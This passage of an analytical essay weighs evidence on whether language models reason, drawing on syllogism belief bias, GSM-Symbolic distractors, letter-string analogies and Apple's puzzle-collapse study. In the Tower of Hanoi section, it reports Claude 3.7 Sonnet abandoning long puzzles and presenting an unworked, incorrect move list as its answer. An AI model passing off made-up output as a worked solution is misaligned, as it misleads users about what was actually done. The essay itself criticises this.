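Kartáč and colleagues argue that such a steep penalty mostly punishes bad luck. The main test had 191 syllogisms, about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility. Even if a model is equally accurate on all four kinds, a few chance errors will make the measured accuracies differ. The content effect ignores the direction of each difference, so these don't cancel out. If *a* is the model's accuracy as a proportion and *N* the number of syllogisms of each kind, the expected content effect of an unbiased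 model is roughly:

200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

For a 98% accurate model, this gives 200 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / (3.14 × 48)), or about 2.3. That alone would reduce its score from 98 to about 45. Only four entries had a content effect that differed significantly from what an unbiased model would get.

Half of the measure is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which is not an effect of content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each syllogism into logical notation and a program called Z3 checks it. Translation errors made the system reject about half of the valid arguments. It correctly judged 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. Believability made little difference, and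 the classic formula gives a gap of −2 points, but the competition's measure gives a content effect of 26.

Some of the answers in the competition's data were wrong as well. Kartáč and colleagues checked the 21 errors their system made on 500 training examples and blamed ten on incorrect labels. One argument had the premises that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion that there are no birds that are not flightless. It was labeled "invalid" even though the conclusion follows, so a person or model that rejected it for being absurd would have been marked correct.

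### Validity and plausibility inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations just before a model gave its verdict on a syllogism. They took the average activations for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The difference is a direction that leads from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true or false.

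The researchers then altered the activations while the model was working, a technique called steering. Adding the validity direction in the later layers turned nearly all "invalid" verdicts into "valid" ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. The plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

The directions for validity and plausibility were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two models from the table above. The researchers also compared validity with two other yes-or-no judgements, whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. Those similarities were never above 0.13, so the similarity between validity and plausibility can't be explained just by both directions standing for "yes".

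Adding the plausibility direction could also change a model's judgement of whether an argument was valid, and adding the validity direction could change its judgement of whether a statement was true. Models in which the two directions were closer tended to have larger belief-bias gaps. Steering activations away from those typical of judging plausibility and towards those typical of judging validity reduced the gap from 35 to 7 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 4 in Qwen3-14B, with no loss of accuracy.

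This is good evidence that the overlap contributes to belief bias, but the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because a chain of thought greatly reduced the gap while leaving the two directions about as close as before. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025), steering with a fixed adjustment reduced the content effect in six of eight small models, but no setting helped the other two. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more flexible method that trains a small network to turn the activations for "All flowers need water" into those for "All X need Y".

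Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the components that do the logical work. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, they gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, incomplete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right continuation is C. They found a process with three stages:

1. Early layers favour B, because B followed "All A are" in the first premise.
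2. Components called attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, detect that B occurs twice. One of them then makes B less likely.
3. Other heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the answer.

Disabling these heads damaged the model's performance, while disabling all the others did not. The heads were still necessary when the researchers replaced the letters with ordinary words, but other heads carrying world knowledge then also influenced the answer. Larger and newer models showed similar patterns, with more heads involved.

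The process works whichever letters are used, so the model isn't recalling a particular sentence. This partly meets the standard of those who think reasoning requires rules that ignore content. But avoiding a repeated term is not a rule of logic. Someone who relied on it alone might also infer "All A are C" from "All A are B" and "All C are B", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism does not amount to general, abstract logic.

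### Does a human-like error imply a human-like process?

A model can make the same error as people without reaching it in the same way. For example, a program could check every syllogism correctly but, on a random 47% of occasions, discard the result and answer by believability. It would always be right when logic and belief agree and right 53% of the time when they conflict. That 47-point gap would match the Plymouth students', but the program would still be a poor model of the human mind.

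The match on individual problems is better evidence, because the syllogisms that are hard for people would not be the same ones that are hard for this program. But a problem with more negatives or a less familiar structure could be hard for two systems that work quite differently.

In the card task, the choice of cards reveals the kind of error. When the rule says that a card with an A has a 3 on the other side, people often choose the A and the 3. When the rule says that a card with an A does not have a 3 on the other side, they tend to choose the same two cards, which are now correct. Psychologists call this matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions and ignore the word "not".

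Abe and colleagues found matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards a rule mentions, in several models. With simple rules about duties, gpt-oss-20b picked the correct card for the second half of the rule 55% of the time. This rose to 95% when a "not" in that half meant that the card the rule mentioned was correct. With arbitrary rules, though, when reasoning models picked unnecessary cards, they more often picked ones the rule did not mention. Lampinen and colleagues had also found fewer matching errors in models than in people. Their models more often chose a card that did not meet the rule's "if" condition, although the errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers.

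The resemblance doesn't extend to human biases in general. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, on 30 decisions, each with a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, clearly affected models in the same direction as people. Four other biases leaned the opposite way in every model, but with only five decisions per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Longer thinking didn't reliably reduce any of these effects.

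Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, was one of the biases that ran opposite to the human direction. Yet *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models revise their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with them, reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. In that test, a thinking mode did suppress the bias in Qwen3-32B. Whether a model shows a human bias evidently depends a good deal on the test.

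Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways models could have acquired content effects. Models may have copied them from people, since their training text contains the bad inferences people make about unbelievable things. Or models may have developed them independently, because most text describes a world in which believable statements are usually true, and expecting such statements helps a model predict the next word. People could have developed the same habit because it usually helps them too. Bertolazzi and colleagues offer a version of the second explanation. They conjecture that models rarely encounter valid arguments with false premises in their training text.

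Removing bad arguments from the training text could test these explanations. It should reduce belief bias if models learn the bias by copying human errors, but not if they learn it from true statements in general. Lampinen and colleagues proposed such experiments but did not run them.

The copying explanation would help a critic who makes the imitation claim, because it treats the error itself as an imitation. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that people also learn from other people's arguments, so a copied habit would not distinguish models from people. The parity argument requires only that people fail the same test, whatever causes the errors. A critic can reply that people and models fail for different reasons, and there is now some evidence that their errors differ, but the critic still has to explain why the human reasons are compatible with reasoning and the model's are not.

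### Does a smaller gap mean better reasoning?

A small gap is evidence of good reasoning only when accuracy is also high, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B have both. If reasoning means reliably drawing correct inferences, these models reason about syllogisms better than the Plymouth students did.

It is less clear what else the results show, because the models may have learned this type of test unusually well. Only 27 of the 64 pairs of premises have a valid conclusion, and a student could memorise them from a logic textbook. The training text of recent models probably includes such textbooks, along with many explanations of belief bias and how to avoid it. Poddar and colleagues also adapted their syllogisms from published psychology experiments. The best models they tested can't simply have remembered the answers to particular arguments, though, because they gave the same verdict at least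 96% of the time when invented words replaced the real ones.

It is sometimes reasonable to consider an argument's content as well as its form. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, suggest that it may be unfair to criticise models for these biases, because human reasoning also includes drawing tentative conclusions from limited information. Existing beliefs are useful evidence for that purpose. An absurd conclusion is often a sign that a premise is false, even if the argument is valid.

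Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when textbook logic and ordinary judgement disagree. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, they used 200 short arguments of ten types, including these:

- Two and two don't make five, so if they do make five, a blue car is parked outside. Classical logic accepts this because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. Most people would reject it.
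- You have a duty to be honest, so you have a duty either to be honest or to lie. Standard logic accepts this too, and it sounds just as wrong.
- You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake. This sounds right, but standard logic doesn't license it.

Four reasoning models did very well on types of argument where logic and ordinary judgement agree, but they almost never gave the everyday answer on arguments like the one about the blue car. Models without reasoning training, including some built from the same base model as a reasoning model, often came closer to everyday judgement when they wrote a chain of thought.

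The study had no human participants. The researchers used the literature and annotators trained in logic to decide which answers matched everyday judgement, so the study doesn't show how often people would give those answers. The basic instructions also didn't specify which standard to use, so applying classical logic to a question about what "follows" is defensible. It is less defensible when the instructions call for plausibility, relevance and common sense, but even then the two gpt-oss models' answers matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgement.

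## Does a fall in accuracy on altered problems show that reasoning was absent?

The best models now make almost no errors on plain syllogisms, so critics who make the imitation claim need a test that these models still fail. They usually choose a perturbation test, which alters a problem in a way meant to keep its solution method the same and measures the fall in accuracy. Teachers similarly change the numbers and ask again when they suspect that a pupil has memorised an answer.

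The argument from such a test runs like this:

1. A model solves a problem.
2. It fails an altered version that the same method would solve.
3. Anyone who solved the original by reasoning would solve the altered version too.
4. So the model did not solve the original by reasoning.

Step 2 fails if the alteration changes the answer or makes it unclear. Step 3 is a prediction about reasoners. Researchers can check it by giving both versions of the problem to people, but they didn't do this in the best-known perturbation test.

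### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems that became a standard test for language models. Because it was so popular, models had probably seen some of the problems in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, therefore turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They set conditions on the variables so that each new problem would have a valid answer, then filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 problems.

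To make a second set, GSM-NoOp, the researchers added clauses that sound relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

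The researchers tested 25 models. Each model received eight worked examples and wrote a chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |

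Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results to support the hypothesis that models can't reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, but they lowered that of Google's Gemma2-9B by about eight points, from 87% to 79%. This could mean that Gemma2-9B had memorised some of the original problems. In that case, 79% is a better estimate than 87% of how well it solves unfamiliar problems. But the fall gives no reason to think that it also answered the remaining 79% from memory.

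The researchers also stressed how much scores varied between sets of 100 problems made from the same templates. Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. But luck alone would produce a good deal of variation. If every answer had an independent 79% chance of being right, the standard deviation of the scores would be √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, which is more than the reported 3.

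After critics led by Desi Ivanova raised statistical objections, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. They rejected those assumptions, arguing that chance should not affect whether a "true reasoner" solves a problem. Its result, right or wrong, should stay the same whenever the names in the problem change.

This is the strictest form of step 3, and the researchers tested no people. They wrote that the variation they saw when only names changed "would not be expected from a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding". In a footnote, they accepted that people vary too, but believed the variation to be extremely small on such simple problems, especially with scratch paper. That is plausible for changed names but less obvious for the irrelevant clauses, which caused the largest falls in accuracy.

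Even if we grant step 3, it applies only to the problems a model fails. GPT-4o solved 63.1% of the problems that contained an irrelevant clause, and the argument gives us no reason to doubt its reasoning on those.

### Was the extra fact really irrelevant?

Small kiwis are still kiwis, so 190 is the better answer to the kiwi problem. But people usually mention facts for a reason, especially when they write school problems, so a sensible reader might decide that Oliver was supposed to throw the small kiwis away.

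The other published examples vary in how easy they are to misread. One asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. That is a fair interpretation, because the donation is a condition in the question itself. Another problem gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The o1-preview model took 10% off, which is hard to see as anything but a mistake.

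Misreading also can't explain all the results for weaker models. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some of them eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant clause, to show that such clauses should be ignored. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Other researchers re-ran the experiment in March 2026 to see whether ambiguity explained the falls in stronger models. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write new distractors, meaning additions intended to be irrelevant. This produced 945 usable problems, which reduced accuracy about as much as Apple's had. They then asked GPT-5.5 to sort the distractors into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and actually relevant. It classified only 117 (12%) as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 points,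 and none of these falls was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some of the rejected distractors were plainly faulty. In one, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and confirmed them as worth two points instead of three, which may well change the total. In one that passed, Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but the problem was about a later period. The version of GPT-4o was the one current when Apple's paper appeared, so its recovery must come from the choice of problems rather than a newer model.

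It is less certain that the audit chose the distractors well. A second audit by Claude Opus 4.6 passed 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two auditors' agreement was only 0.32 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But the models' losses were also indistinguishable from zero on Opus's larger selection, so the result depends less on one auditor's judgment.

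The larger problem is that both auditors were language models. If they call a distractor ambiguous whenever they are inclined to use it in the solution, the audit will remove the problems that models get wrong, even if people would find them clear. Human auditors could rule this out. We also don't know how many of the original distractors had the same faults, because no one outside Apple has that information. The re-run is therefore a good reason not to treat GPT-4o's 63.1% as a measure of how often it fails to reason, but we can't get the correct figure from it.

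### Failures in newer tests

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem now lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand pairs of original and altered problems. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions. The altered problems were public before the model's training ended, so it may have seen some of them.

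One of the problems that Haiku got wrong every time shows why the answer key needs checking too. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Each flower is 12 inches across, so she has to keep a gap of 1.5 feet from one plant to the next. She already has 17 flowers, and more cost $6 each. How much will she spend to fill the bed?

- The key says $342. This comes from dividing 111 by 1.5 to get 74 plants and subtracting 17, as if the plants themselves took up no room.
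- Haiku's answer was about $162. It seems to have allowed 2.5 feet for each plant and its gap, which gives 44 plants.
- If we take the wording literally, the answer is $168. The last plant needs no gap after it, so 45 plants and 44 gaps fill exactly 111 feet, and Pat needs 28 more plants.

Kutakh attributes the error to the model's "fundamental understanding of the problem", but also suggests giving such problems to people to see whether the wording is at fault. Haiku's answer was much closer than the answer key to the answer a literal reading gives.

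Irrelevant information still makes some models less accurate. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the same 100 problems as Apple and used automatic checks to confirm that added sentences were irrelevant. Two of the stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost unaffected. The smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash did less well in *BanglaMATH* (2025), which used school problems in Bangla and reports that Gemini and DeepSeek V3 both lost about 20% of their accuracy when two distractors were added.

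Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided the ambiguity by generating each problem from a diagram of quantities that depend on one another, then adding quantities that the solution never uses. On problems needing five steps, GPT-4.1 produced a fully correct chain of equations 26% of the time with one distractor and 2% with fifteen. Ambiguity can't explain this fall, because the distractors were irrelevant by construction. The figures are hard to compare with those for ordinary arithmetic, though, because a single wrong equation made the whole solution count as wrong, and accuracy on final answers fell less.

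Golsefid also changed some problems so that they had no answer. When essential information was missing, the models declined to answer or pointed out the gap in 92 to 95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, three of the four models noticed only 7 or 8% of the time, and otherwise calculated a number. The fourth, Microsoft's phi4-mini, noticed 47% of the time, although it was the weakest at ordinary arithmetic. Golsefid had told the models to give a final numerical answer, which may have encouraged them to produce one, but they noticed missing information despite the same instructions.

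### How people handle irrelevant and impossible problems

Schoolchildren make both of these mistakes. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, reports that extra information lowers accuracy because students believe they should use every number in a problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models may subtract the small kiwis because problems in their training data called for subtraction in similar places. Both explanations involve a habit that works well on ordinary problems, where every number has a purpose.

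Some tests measure the ability to ignore irrelevant numbers as a separate skill. A fifth-grade arithmetic test described in *Too anxious to control* has separate sets of problems with and without distraction. In one problem with distraction, Lisa has 2 marbles and 3 stickers and then gets 40 marbles, and students must work out how many marbles she has now.

But the effect on children isn't always large enough to detect. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found that irrelevant numbers did not make problems significantly harder for pupils in grades 3 to 6, though needing a second step did. The kind of distractor may matter, since stickers are easy to leave out of a count of marbles, while small kiwis still belong in a count of kiwis.

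In one version of the best-known unanswerable problem in mathematics education, children are told that there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain is. Many add the numbers and answer 36. Like the models in Golsefid's test, they carry out a calculation that makes no sense. Most teachers conclude that these children have learned a bad lesson about what school problems require, and few would conclude that they can't reason.

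These findings count against step 3 as a strict rule, because some people who can reason give worse answers when a problem contains irrelevant information. They don't show that people would lose as much accuracy as the models did. Adults with pencil and paper might lose almost nothing on Apple's problems, as Mirzadeh and colleagues assume. A simple test would be to give people the same original and altered problems and compare their fall in accuracy with the models' fall.

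### Letter strings and altered alphabets

Researchers did make that comparison in a dispute about letter-string analogies, a kind of problem Douglas Hofstadter devised to study how people make analogies. For example, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall, and the kinds of problem the students found hard tended to be hard for GPT-3 too. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without special training.

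One objection was that any language model's training text contains the ordinary alphabet many times. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West gave people and GPT-3 problems in a made-up alphabet, some of which moved letters two places instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell extended the idea in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by changing the positions of 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replacing the letters with symbols. They tested 263 people and three GPT models, and showed the new alphabet with every problem.

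The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets. An added difference is a way in which the string to be changed differs from the example, such as reversed order or doubled letters.

| Who answered | No added difference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
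| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with altered alphabets and worst with symbols. The parity argument therefore can't be used to defend the models on these problems. On the harder problems, both people and models did badly, and the contrast between them was weaker. People's accuracy also dropped substantially on symbol problems with one added difference.

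Lewis and Mitchell found another contrast in grids of numbers with one blank cell. When the blank was in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 solved 81% and people solved 72%. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%. GPT-4 could correctly identify where the blank was, so its lower score wasn't simply due to misreading the layout.

In a third test, participants had to say which of two stories was more like a given story. The correct story often resembled the given one sentence by sentence, so the researchers rewrote it to remove the resemblance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%, even though the analogy hadn't changed. With only 18 stories, it isn't clear that GPT-4's fall was really larger. The strict version of step 3 would imply that the human participants weren't reasoning about the original stories either.

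### Was counting the obstacle?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that problems with altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet to solve the problems, and that language models are bad at counting. Counting would then be an auxiliary factor, and failure would be weak evidence that a model can't reason by analogy.

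They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it usually wrote code to look up the letters' positions and then worked out the rule from the numbers. Going by the published error counts, it solved 40 of 60 problems with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps. Its overall performance did not differ significantly from that of 196 new human participants, who also did worse on two-place steps. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. A second made-up alphabet gave nearly the same results as the first, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the problems.

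Many of the errors were also reasonable answers under a different rule. For example, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w* if the letters are sorted into the order of the new alphabet, which is the intended rule, but also if the second and fourth letters are swapped. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. Webb and colleagues report that 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data did the same.

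Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the problems require counting. A solver needs to know only which letter comes after *b*, not that *b* is the sixth letter of the new alphabet. In their checks, GPT-4 correctly named the next letter every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. They added that Hofstadter's problems were meant to avoid arithmetic, so solving them by turning letters into numbers defeats their purpose.

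They seem to be right about one-place steps. The experiment with code doesn't isolate the effect of counting, because the researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer but let GPT-4 with code write out its reasoning. GPT-4 may have done better with code because it could count, because it could work through the problem in stages, or both. Without code, it may have been able to find the next letter but not to do so several times in a row without writing anything down.

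Lewis and Mitchell showed that GPT-4, answering immediately, did much worse than people on simple problems in an unfamiliar alphabet. This is good evidence that these models lacked a human-like general ability to solve analogies in that setting. Webb and colleagues showed that the same model could reach roughly human accuracy with different tools and instructions, which is good evidence that it could do more than repeat patterns from the ordinary alphabet. But their explanation doesn't obviously cover the grids, where moving the blank created no need to count.

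Later work gives some support to both sides. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 70B did worse the further an alphabet departed from the usual order. The researchers also looked for signs that the model internally represented "next" the same way for different alphabets and other kinds of list, but didn't find the pattern they expected. Differences between the tasks could explain that.

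*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on the scrambled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the problems with one-place steps and 97.3% of those with two-place steps. Kimi-K3 solved 90.5% and 85.3%, and the weakest model, GLM-5.3, solved 58.7% and 29.5%. Human participants in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on two-place steps, so four of the five models beat them and GLM-5.3 did much worse.

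If we judge reasoning by performance on this altered alphabet, GPT-5.4 now has a stronger claim to it than the average participant. A critic could reply that GPT-5.4 may have trained on the problems, which have been public since 2023. Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and tested no new people, so their results can't confirm or rule this out. Giving both people and models a freshly scrambled alphabet would be a better test.

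## Does breaking down on long problems show that reasoning was absent?

Another way to test whether a model has grasped a method is to make a problem longer while keeping its rules the same. Someone who can add two-digit numbers can also add twenty-digit numbers, given paper and enough time. If a model solves short versions but fails on long ones, critics infer that it never learned the method.

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

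- Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping. Red and blue counters in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards.
- River Crossing. Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
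- Blocks World. The player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with closely related models that don't write a long chain of thought, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" switched on and off. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size.

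On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models, which often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero.

The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but shortened near the point of collapse, even though the models usually had plenty of room left to continue. When the researchers put a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

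### How small errors add up

To move a stack of n discs, you move the top n − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1. Eight discs need 255 moves and ten need 1,023.

If a model gets each move right with probability p and one mistake ruins the solution, its chance of solving a puzzle of n moves is pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it has about a 77% chance of solving eight discs, which take 255 moves, and about a 36% chance of solving ten, which take 1,023. The table shows the chance of success, in per cent, at three levels of accuracy.

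| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 | 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01 | 36 | 90 |

Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success, so a small, constant error rate per move can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight discs and collapsed at nine. An accuracy of 99.3% per move would give about 17% with eight discs and 3% with nine, so 25 failures in 25 attempts at nine discs would not be surprising. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) argue in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that the Apple researchers should have compared their results with this kind of baseline.

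The calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every move, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same assumptions but reports that real models' accuracy changes during a task and that they sometimes correct themselves. *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors on long puzzles cluster at a few hard steps.

A constant error rate also fits Claude's results badly. According to Marcus, Claude's accuracy was under 80% with seven discs and almost zero with eight. If it was close to 80% with seven, squaring it predicts about 64% with eight. With eight discs, models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, Claude would have solved the five-disc puzzle only about half the time, but it almost always succeeded, so even the early moves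 of a larger puzzle were evidently less reliable than the moves of a smaller one.

The arithmetic also doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, or why models failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues print part of a chain of thought in which Claude tries to get just two pairs across. It rejects several legal moves as violations, then accepts a plan that leaves an actor with the wrong agent and calls it "Perfect!" The prompt included a correct solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format. The researchers chose this excerpt, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the length of the problem can't explain them here.

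The Apple researchers tried to rule out accumulated error by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. The model then collapsed at eight discs instead of nine, which shows that randomness in choosing tokens wasn't the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so errors could still have accumulated.

### Did the models run out of room?

One early reply was that the models ran out of space to write their answers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes ten tokens, so thirteen discs would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000 in Apple's tests. But eight discs would need only about 2,550, so the limit can't explain a collapse at that size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models on up to eight discs and found no answers cut short.

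The technology news site The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the paper, written largely by Claude Opus, as a joke and that it was full of errors. But the paper was right about River Crossing. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had counted every failure on those versions against the models. In a revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

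Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, thought that the models had stopped trying. He reran the Tower of Hanoi test in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025). With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working it out. Giving up early would explain the shorter chains of thought. Chan calls this behaviour evidence of good judgement, which is a fair description of declining the work but not of presenting a made-up list as the answer.

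Something similar may explain why accuracy per move fell on larger puzzles. Lawsen notes that on these puzzles models tend to go straight to the final list of moves without writing down where the discs are after each one. A model that did this would be more likely to lose track of the discs early on.

To separate answer length from difficulty, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight discs, which counts against the view that it was only avoiding a long answer. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four discs. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops. Each result comes from ten attempts per puzzle size with one model.

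The same researchers reran River Crossing using only solvable versions. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle has an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated until everyone is across. This keeps every actor with their agent and takes 197 crossings, so Gemini could produce a long correct solution when the pattern was simple. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs, and a collapse at a certain length on one puzzle doesn't show a general limit on the length of solutions a model can produce.

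### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Critics rely heavily on the finding that giving models the algorithm didn't help, which seems to suggest that the models have trouble following logical steps. But the algorithm was unlikely to help much, because the models probably already knew it. The method for Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, and when Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Even so, Goedecke notes in a blog post on the study that some models managed one more disc with the algorithm than without it.

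Shojaee and colleagues answer that the results were much the same for Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. They say the models only had to carry out prescribed steps. But the algorithm they supplied for this puzzle requires trying each possible move and backtracking whenever a sequence of moves fails. The model still has to search for a solution, so the test doesn't isolate its ability to follow instructions.

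*LEAD* gives better evidence that carrying out a method is a problem in itself. It also put the solution strategy in the prompt, but accuracy still fell quickly on long problems made of simple steps. Breaking the task into parts was necessary for stable results.

How much this matters depends on what we mean by reasoning. If reasoning means succeeding reliably, the models reasoned well about small puzzles and poorly about large ones. If it requires following a general rule, failure on large puzzles is evidence that the model wasn't following one, but only if we have ruled out other causes, such as losing track of the discs. Success with five discs is also weak evidence that the model was following a rule, since its training text could have included the 31 moves.

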